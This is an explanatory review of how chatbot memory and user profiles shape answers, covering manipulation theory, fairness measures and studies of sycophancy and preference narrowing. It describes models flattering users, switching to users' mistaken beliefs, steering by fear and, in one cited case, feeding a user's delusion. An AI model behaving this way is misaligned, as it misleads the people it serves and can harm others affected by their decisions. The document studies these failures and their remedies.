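# Personalisation, manipulation and fairness as trustworthiness issues in user-facing LLM systems

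## What do personalisation, manipulation and fairness mean for a chatbot?

A user-facing LLM system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product in which a person converses with a large language model (LLM). Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers people prefer. The operator's written instructions, the interface and, increasingly, stored information about the user also shape each reply. This stored information raises three questions about trustworthiness, meaning the properties that would justify relying on a system: how far the system should adapt to the user, how it may influence them, and whether it serves different people equally well.

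Suppose two people ask the same assistant how to save money. Dana earns £23,000 a year in Hull, rents her flat, and has mentioned in earlier chats that she is afraid of losing her job. Tom earns £90,000 in London and worries that his friends are getting richer than he is. The assistant has stored all of this. A competent human adviser would give them different advice, because Dana probably needs cash she can reach quickly, while Tom can afford to lock some money away.

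### Personalisation

Personalisation means changing a system's answers according to what it knows or infers about the user. The information may come from a user profile, which is a stored summary of attributes and preferences that goes into the model's input, or from a memory, which holds records of earlier conversations for use in later ones. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that, at the time, ChatGPT could keep a user's name for future chats whether the user had stated it or only implied it, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asked everyone for a first name.

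Much of the debate about where adaptation should stop goes back to *Personalisation within bounds* by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023). They wrote before the big public chatbots personalised at scale, but expected them to start soon. They distinguished three things a model can adapt to. An assistant that remembers Dana's rent has adapted to knowledge about her. One that keeps its answers short because she likes them short has adapted to a preference, and one that rules out interest-bearing accounts because of her religious convictions has adapted to her values. Their taxonomy pairs many of the benefits of personalisation with a corresponding risk.

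| Level | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to reach an answer | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
| Individual | Utility: answers that fit the user's needs | Addiction and over-reliance; homogenised behaviour and reinforced biases |
| Individual | Autonomy: more control over how the model behaves | Profiling: assumptions drawn from demographic or geographic data |
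| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism and unhealthy attachment; loss of privacy |
| Societal | Inclusion of people whose dialects or disabilities models serve badly | Unequal access to the technology |
| Societal | Representation of more diverse values | Polarisation into echo chambers |
| Societal | Wider participation in shaping models | Malicious use, including fraud, disinformation and political or commercial persuasion |
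| Societal | Higher labour productivity | Lost jobs; environmental costs |

Two entries, manipulation and quality of service, look different now. Kirk and colleagues placed manipulation under malicious use, as something a bad actor does with a model, but other researchers worry at least as much about manipulation that no one told the model to carry out. Kirk and colleagues also treated quality of service mainly as a benefit, since a personalised model might understand non-native speakers better. They mentioned only indirectly, under profiling, that knowing the user could make the answer worse.

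### Forms of influence

Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Some philosophers reserve the word for appeals to reason, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses the broad sense, and much of the later measurement work builds on its vocabulary.

Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. For example, the assistant tells Dana that three months' rent in an easy-access account would carry her through a spell without work, and shows the calculation. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues count an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental short cuts or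 by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An assistant that keeps returning to Dana's fear of redundancy until she buys an insurance policy, without comparing it with any other, would meet all three. Deception is a kind of manipulation that works by planting a false belief, such as that the offer ends tonight.

Coercion falls outside persuasion on this scheme, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. The assistant would be coercing Dana if it locked her out of her own financial records until she bought the policy. A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is gentler. It changes the setting in which someone makes a choice,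 as a pre-ticked monthly transfer into savings does. Susser and colleagues consider some nudges manipulative, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in judgement or corrects one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they suspect that placing salads at eye level in a cafeteria may be.

Real conversations mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. They also note that a sound argument is not rational persuasion if it is in jargon the listener cannot follow. So honest persuasion involves some adaptation to the listener.

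Influence can do harm in two ways. Process harm is the wrong of the manipulative attempt itself. If the assistant frightens Dana into building an emergency fund she needed, she ends up better off, but it has still exploited her fear when it could have shown her the figures. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when influence succeeds, and it can occur without manipulation. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, a system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

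There is still disagreement about how bad process harm is. El-Sayed and colleagues follow the common view that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. They consider it wrong because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes the link to autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. This is a good reason to measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define propensity as how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy as how far people change their beliefs or actions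 after talking to it.

### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. That fits a model that quietly picks whichever framing works best on Tom's envy, but it fits other cases badly. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them. Requiring only the intention to be hidden doesn't help much, since a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the aim plain. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the covert kind, and they argue that once people notice an influence they can take account of it like any other.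 That seems too optimistic about guilt, which often works on people who see what is going on.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a health chatbot that looks through a user's purchases and tells the user to be ashamed of a meal. The reproach itself is not hidden, so a designer who screens only for hidden influence could allow it, while one who defines manipulation as pressure would block it. The definition also determines whether disclosure helps. Telling users about the influence ends the manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but not if pressure also counts. Klenk himself proposes that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the chosen method reveals reasons to the target. He used to call this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested laziness, when a manipulator may plan with great care.

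Intent is even harder to establish for a machine. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm could easily end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulation in a human, although no one chose them. One can say that manipulation needs no intention, or that it does and the algorithm is therefore only doing something similar. One can also blame the designers for taking too little care. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a language model could come to manipulate people without being asked to. It may imitate manipulative passages in its training text, or training on human feedback may reward it for manipulation if that makes users' approval easier to win.

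Carroll and colleagues keep some role for intent. They say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One version of the test they discuss has four conditions: other actions were available, the system can observe the result, it foresees that the action will bring the result about, and the result benefits it. Checking foresight and benefit requires knowing what the system predicts and what it is pursuing, and an outsider cannot easily read either from a language model. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, dropped the requirement of intent and conceded that their definition might then be too broad.

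When a system's intentions are uncertain, the workable approach is to judge its output and the likely effect on reasoning, as El-Sayed and colleagues do with their three conditions. Evaluators can then score a transcript without establishing what the model intended. Akbulut and colleagues, from the same line of work, again write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning, although they count cues in text. A definition that leaves out intent can still allow for responsibility. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, treats the algorithm itself as the manipulator and concludes that the company releasing it is responsible for taking precautions. A drawback of judging output is that raters will disagree about borderline cases, because appeals to emotion are part of ordinary honest talk and no agreed rule separates those that undermine reasoning from those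 that inform it.

### Trust and fairness

Trust is an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions when the situation is uncertain. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, add the usual criterion that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Tom's trust in the assistant is warranted if he trusts it because its earlier figures proved correct, but not if he trusts it because it has picked up his sense of humour, even when its figures happen to be right. El-Sayed and colleagues list mirroring, praise and apparent shared interests among the features that build rapport, and rapport makes people more receptive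 to both sound arguments and manipulation.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a stable standard, which a system alters when it changes its user's beliefs, preferences or goals. Suppose months of conversation turn Dana from wanting a safety cushion to wanting high returns. She may then think the advice was excellent because she is judging it by preferences that came from the advice. Benk and Sokol's argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment on it, but it means that user satisfaction is weak evidence of good service wherever the system has helped shape what satisfies the user.

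Most earlier research on fairness in algorithms concerned people whom a system assesses, such as someone applying for a bank loan. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards these people third-person fairness, and fairness towards the person using the chatbot first-person fairness. First-person fairness matters here because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. Eloundou and colleagues swapped users' names and compared ChatGPT's replies. They considered a difference most harmful when one answer was of lower quality, for example less accurate, or perpetuated a harmful stereotype.

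A fair chatbot can give different users different answers. Dana and Tom should get different answers because their incomes differ, but it is less clear that their names alone should make a difference. Eloundou and colleagues present an argument against using names, that nobody can reliably infer demographic attributes from them, and an argument in favour, that some demographic tailoring might serve users better on average. Income and location also correlate with ethnicity and class, so a system that uses them can treat groups differently without ever seeing a name.

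### One fact, three effects

If the assistant knows that Dana fears for her job, it can give her a better answer by pointing her towards savings that she can withdraw at once. It can also use that fact to steer her. Susser and colleagues imagined banks targeting financially desperate people with advertisements for high-interest loans, and a chatbot could make the same offer mid-conversation, in the tone of an adviser. The same fact can also lead to worse service, if the assistant assumes that an anxious person on a low income wants something simple and leaves out the employer's pension contribution that it explains to Tom.

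El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in personalisation itself. Giving someone with a history of burnout tailored reasons to take a break is persuasion done well. But the same tailoring makes manipulative tactics more effective, such as fearmongering aimed at someone prone to anxiety. A list of what the system stores about Dana therefore can't show whether it is persuading or manipulating her. Her own chat may not show it either, since she never sees Tom's to compare. Eloundou and colleagues similarly point out that small biases linked to users' names can add up across hundreds of millions of users even if no single user detects them. To find such effects, researchers have to compare groups of people or large batches of replies, and they mostly report the results in one of two measures.

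### Percentage points and odds ratios

A percentage-point shift is the difference between two percentages. If 20% of people choose a savings product without talking to the chatbot and 40% choose it after talking to it, the shift is 20 percentage points, and the relative increase is 100% because the share has doubled. In many persuasion experiments, including that of Akbulut and colleagues, participants instead rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the shift is measured in points on that scale. An average move from 50 to 58 could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. The chatbot's added effect is the difference from a comparison group. If the chatbot group moves by 12 points and a group that only read an information sheet moves by 4, the added effect is 8 points.

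An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). At 20% the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and at 40% they are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The people in this example became exactly twice as likely to choose the product, though it is easy to misread the odds ratio as "2.67 times as likely".

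Researchers report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. But the same odds ratio can correspond to very different percentage-point changes, depending on the starting share. An odds ratio of 2.67 could mean a rise from 1% to about 2.6%, or from 50% to about 73%.

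## How does knowing the user change what a model says?

A month after her last chat with the assistant, Dana asks it whether she should lend her cousin £2,000 to open a café. She doesn't mention her wage, her rent or her fear of redundancy. Unless the developer has retrained the model on her data, the model can use this information only if it is included as text in the same input as her question.

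### From stored facts to a reply

After a conversation ends, a memory system passes the transcript to a language model, which picks out short statements worth keeping, such as "rents a flat in Hull" or "worried about losing her job". Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide such systems into three stages: extracting these snippets, retrieving the ones that seem relevant to a new conversation, and formatting them as text for the model to read. A user profile condenses this kind of information further. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave their simulated users profiles with ten fields: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and stated preferences.

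Retrieval starts when Dana sends her question. Some systems first decide whether the question calls for memories at all. If it does, the system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of each stored passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *h*) = (*q* · *h*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*h*‖)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a memory is (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A memory at (4, −3) scores 0. The system then selects the highest-scoring passages. Wang and colleagues used the top three in their main experiment.

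A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but one may still not be useful for the other. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution, and the stored memory is that the user once enjoyed the food in Paris. Dana's question could likewise bring up an old chat about her favourite café ahead of the one about her overdraft.

The model can also infer things about a user that nobody stored. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave two models transcripts of people's ordinary chats and asked the models to guess each person's politics. By the participants' own ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. In normal use, the model makes this inference as it processes the text rather than in a separate step.

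Finally, the system joins the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages, the profile and the question into one input. The model then generates its reply a word or part of a word at a time, based on everything that came before. The input doesn't mark which facts are relevant to the café loan, so the model has to infer this. It may also have been instructed to personalise, which encourages it to use whatever facts are there. Outsiders can see little of how commercial chatbots build their profiles, so the researchers below mostly built their own simplified pipelines.

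### Why training favours agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring the user excessively. A common explanation is that it comes from the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

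Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people prefer agreeable answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points in favour of agreeable answers. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. It was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was correct. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so the bias depends a good deal on whom developers ask and how.

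This weakens but doesn't refute the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. A model trained mostly on examples where the user was right could still learn that agreeing is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a model on them, so this is a conjecture.

Developers can replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that uses a rubric to score another model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an innocent-sounding rubric can reward agreement. When asked for criteria for "supportiveness", Claude Opus wrote a rubric that penalised answers for challenging the user's position. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 such values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately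 in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the suppressing rubrics. The gap is small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they expected them to produce one. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Three failures, four conditions

Wang and colleagues' framework, PRISK, tests what happens when personal context is added to a question. They ran about 3,000 manually verified test cases on 13 models under four conditions: no personal context, a profile, retrieved memories, and both. Some profiles came from Reddit posts, while the other profiles and all the memories were synthetic. The memories were close in subject to the question but contained nothing that would help answer it.

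They looked for three failures. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't need. Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful. The third is sycophancy. An LLM judge scored irrelevant personalisation and most of the sycophancy cases from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. For narrowing, they report the percentage of useful options that an answer includes. A higher number is better in every case. The averages over the 13 models were:

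| Measure | No context | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful options included | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues' main result is an average degradation of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on the three measures. They don't define these percentages, but the figures match the drops from the first column to the last, allowing for rounding, so they are points on a 100-point scale. The relative declines would be about 46%, 51% and 71%. The percentages measure how far the judge's average scores fell, not how often something went wrong. The 45.9% is a fall of 1.8 points on the original five-point scale, and doesn't mean that 45.9% of answers contained an irrelevant personal detail.

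The near-perfect starting score for irrelevant personalisation is also unsurprising, because a model with no profile has no personal details to bring up. Adding memories alone lowered the score only slightly, while adding a profile alone roughly halved it. Scores also varied widely between models. With both a profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

The judge's reliability is one reason for caution. Six people checked 102 of its verdicts and endorsed 84% to 90% of them, depending on the failure. But for irrelevant personalisation and sycophancy, they saw the judge's score and reasons and said whether these were sound. That is an easier test to pass than having people score the answers independently and comparing their scores with the judge's.

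### Fewer options

The narrowing test needs a list of everything a good answer could include. Wang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests for advice to the models on behalf of 50 simulated users, pooled the suggestions for each request and merged duplicates. They then marked which suggestions would be useful to each user. The list omits any option that no model suggested.

Suppose Dana asks how to earn some extra money. The pooled list has 20 options, of which 10 would be useful to her. The generic answer, given without any profile, lists 8 options. The personalised answer lists 5, of which 4 are useful. PRISK describes the difference with three ratios:

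- Coverage is the share of all options that the answer mentions: 5/20 = 0.25.
- Useful-item recall is the share of the useful options that it mentions: 4/10 = 0.40.
- Relative coverage compares the personalised answer with the generic one: 5/8, or about 0.63.

Four of Dana's five suggestions suit her, so she may well be pleased with the answer, but she can't see the six other useful suggestions it left out. However, longer lists tend to score higher on recall, and someone who wants three good ideas is no worse off for missing the other seven. Narrowing is most harmful when the person is still exploring or when the omissions follow a pattern.

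To find patterns, Wang and colleagues compute an attribute exclusion rate. They check whether each user's answer left out an option that would have been useful. They then take the share of users with some attribute, such as being a woman, for whom this happened, and subtract the share among users without it. If the answers leave out consulting for 15 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men to whom it would have been useful, the rate is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. A rate of zero means both groups missed out equally often.

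Wang and colleagues treat a large value as evidence that the attribute causes the omission, which is justified only if the groups are otherwise alike. Young users in their data are also more likely to be students, for example, and an option can count as missing more often for one group simply because more people in that group would find it useful.

Answers to a question about side income steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, women towards crafts and freelance photography, and people in poor health away from consulting. This case study covered only one question, but it shows how a list of sensible suggestions can carry a stereotype.

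### Facts that have no bearing on the question

Irrelevant personalisation is often just silly. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a user, then added that, as a retired police officer, he might like to think of it as resembling crime statistics. It can also be intrusive. A student who asked what a balance sheet shows got an explanation followed by remarks about new parenthood, money worries and lost sleep. Adding a user profile also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% in tests of maths, general knowledge and common sense.

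In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge how much a stored preference should affect an answer. Each item in their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a preference with a request, and the preference should either dominate the answer, support it or play no part. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time and the four models between 6% and 38%, even though the models were instructed to consider whether each memory applied. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

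The models rarely made the opposite mistake of overlooking a preference that mattered. Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures only partly support this, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest when it had a single preference to ignore. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger versions were better at leaving the profile out within two model families.

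### Agreement and perspective

Jain and colleagues separate two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's self-image, as when Dana describes an argument with her cousin and the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy mirrors the user's views in the way an answer frames a subject. For example, if Dana asks about rent controls, the assistant might explain them as someone with her politics would, without saying she is right.

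Unusually, Jain and colleagues used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot set up for the study whatever they would normally ask an LLM, on average 90 times each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without this history. They adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the writer was at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

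| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the real conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would rise from 30% to roughly 75%. For the first three models, a short profile raised the rate far more than the full conversations it was drawn from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the input with unrelated synthetic conversations, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it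 produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, which had to be dropped.

The results differed for perspective sycophancy. Participants rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average. Ratings rose only where the model had an accurate picture of the person's politics, and were a quarter to half a point higher when that picture was very accurate than when the model had none. Unlike telling people they were in the right, echoing their views requires information about what those views are.

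PRISK gives the model a profile stating the user's preference, for instance that the user admires one school of philosophy and dislikes another, and then asks it to assess a thinker from one of those schools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance score fell from 55.1 without a profile to 0.9 with one. When Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side, so those answers can't be a guide to the philosopher's merits.

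### Whose profile, and in what role

A user profile might make a model agree more because it describes the user, or just because it adds personal-sounding text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular simulated user. They counted agreement only when the claim needed correcting or qualifying.

Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. The effect was positive in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found that unrelated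 text can increase it. The two groups used different filler and models, so the discrepancy may not mean much.

The seven points found by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is also far below Jain and colleagues' 45 and PRISK's 62. PRISK's sycophancy score mostly reflects any lean towards the user compared with a generic answer, even a harmless one. Jain and colleagues used only situations in which the user was at fault, and told the model to personalise. The figure from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is the most relevant of the three to how often a profile turns a needed correction into agreement, but it comes from invented users and messages designed to provoke the failure, so it isn't a rate for everyday use.

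The effect of personalisation also depends on the model's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish emotional alignment (such as warmth and validation) from epistemic alignment (adopting the user's beliefs). They generated answers from nine models with and without a randomly assigned persona, then had an LLM judge compare the two. A result of 50% would mean the persona made no difference.

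When the model gave open-ended personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. So the model became warmer and more willing to question the premise. In a debate, where the model had already taken a position, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. Over ten rounds of argument, the model gave up its position more often when rebuttals drew on the persona's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a persona alone.

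The adviser result is encouraging, but the personas were random, so the traits had no real connection with the problem. A model that attributes someone's question to their anxious personality has questioned the framing, but it may not understand the problem any better. Kelley and Riedl also found no change in how models assigned blame in Reddit dilemmas like those used by Jain and colleagues. A plausible reason is that their prompts left the model free to ignore the persona.

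### What memory keeps and what it drops

In PRISK, memories did less damage than profiles. Bensal and colleagues found much larger effects of memory, probably because their memories contained the user's mistake. In their benchmark, MIST, a simulated user expresses a misconception in one conversation, and the model later answers a question on the same point. They count how often a model that answers correctly without any history switches to the user's wrong answer.

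On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When a commercial memory system replaced the transcript, the rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% with the transcript to at most 3.7% with a memory system.

Extraction is the main suspected cause. Suppose Dana says that premium bonds always beat a savings account, and the assistant explains why that is wrong. A system that extracts only from the user's turns will store "believes premium bonds always beat savings accounts" and discard the explanation. Mem0 behaved much like this, since it made almost no difference whether the simulated assistant had supported or criticised the mistake. But when the user admitted the error, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

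Labelling context as memory also affects what models say. When Bensal and colleagues showed models the full conversation but presented it as stored memories, how often they switched answers on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. This influence can help when the user is right. With correct beliefs in memory, models that had been wrong on a moral question switched to the right answer in at least 72% of cases.

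Some newer assistants decide for themselves what to save to memory. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with sixteen models. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

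When the agent had saved the user's claim, its follow-up answers relied on that claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. Part of that gap could arise because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to use it, but the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user gave it, for instance by recording a passing opinion as settled fact. Newer models did much better overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But even in the newest generation of models, failure was 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim.

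### What agreeable advice does to people

These experiments all measure the model's answers, and an agreeable answer might not harm the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) examined the effect on people. According to Kelley and Riedl, it found that sycophantic answers led people to judge their own behaviour as more morally right and made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. If Dana has quarrelled with her cousin over the loan, an assistant that takes her side could make her less likely to apologise to her cousin, who has no say in the conversation.

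These results concern people's judgements and intentions. They do not establish what people later did about the conflict, or the role of memory. It is reasonable to infer that a profile that makes a model more agreeable will strengthen such effects, but Jain and colleagues, who studied real users with real histories, did not examine how the advice affected them.

People also have difficulty noticing sycophancy. In PRISK, resistance to sycophancy fell by more than 60 points between no context and full context, while the average usefulness rating fell only from 3.9 to 3.8 out of 5. Kelley and Riedl cite evidence that people place more trust in models that share their opinions. This fits Benk and Sokol's warning about relying on user satisfaction.

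Jain and colleagues cite one of the worst known cases, in which a man became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. We can't tell from such cases how much of the delusion the chatbot caused.

### What reduces the problem, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider whether it needs the user's profile and memories before it answers. When Wang and colleagues tried this, it nearly eliminated irrelevant personalisation in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score, for example, rose from 15.6 to 91.0. It did much less for the other failures. GPT-5.4-mini's recall of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal context. It is easier for a model to delete an irrelevant remark about someone's old job than to recover options it never considered.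 GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to sycophancy improved from 20.3 to 48.0, about half its score without context.

Feng and colleagues propose a more structured version, RP-Reasoner, which infers what the user probably meant from how they phrased the request. It uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an intention, given the request and the memory, is proportional to the probability of that intention given the memory alone, multiplied by the probability that a user with that intention would phrase the request this way. Suppose the memory of the user who likes strong rhythms implies a 60% chance that they want energetic music and a 40% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wants energetic music would ask for help falling asleep perhaps 2% of the time, and someone who wants calm music 50% of the time. The products are 0.012 and 0.20, so the probability that the user wants calm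 music is 0.20/0.212, or about 94%. The method resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases that Feng and colleagues had collected from a commercial assistant.

Other remedies change the memory itself. Bensal and colleagues tried three on Mem0 and also checked how well the system still answered factual questions about long past conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Switches to the user's wrong moral answer | Correct answers about past conversations |
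|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract from the assistant's turns too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Only the warning reduced recall, and only slightly. The other two have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Extracting from both speakers often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, so Dana might end up with a note that she both believes and disbelieves in premium bonds. The summaries could not reconcile new information with old, which would matter more as chats accumulate over the years.

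Mao and colleagues found that when agents write their own notes, retracting a claim in conversation helped less than asking the agent to correct or delete the note. In Hermes-Agent, with follow-up questions in the same field as the claim, retraction lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, editing the note lowered it to 30.3%, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it further, to 27.8%. Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim brought failure down to about the level of runs in which it had saved nothing. All of these results come from one model, MiniMax-M3.

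It is mostly unknown how much these measures reduce useful personalisation. Mao and colleagues did not measure this, and an agent that treats all its notes as unreliable will presumably also discount a note about a nut allergy. Bensal and colleagues measured recall of past conversations, which shows that the facts are still available but not that the advice still fits the person. RPEval comes closest to measuring the loss, because it also counts ignoring a relevant preference as an error.

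Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. That would work for a question about the French Revolution, but it is harder for Dana's loan, because the assistant needs to know about her rent and job to tell her that she probably can't afford it.

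## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

Language models can flatter users for what they already believe, but they can also try to change users' minds. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven early experiments, summarised in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), found that models were about as persuasive as humans on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message.

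### Models against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who are good at persuading, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

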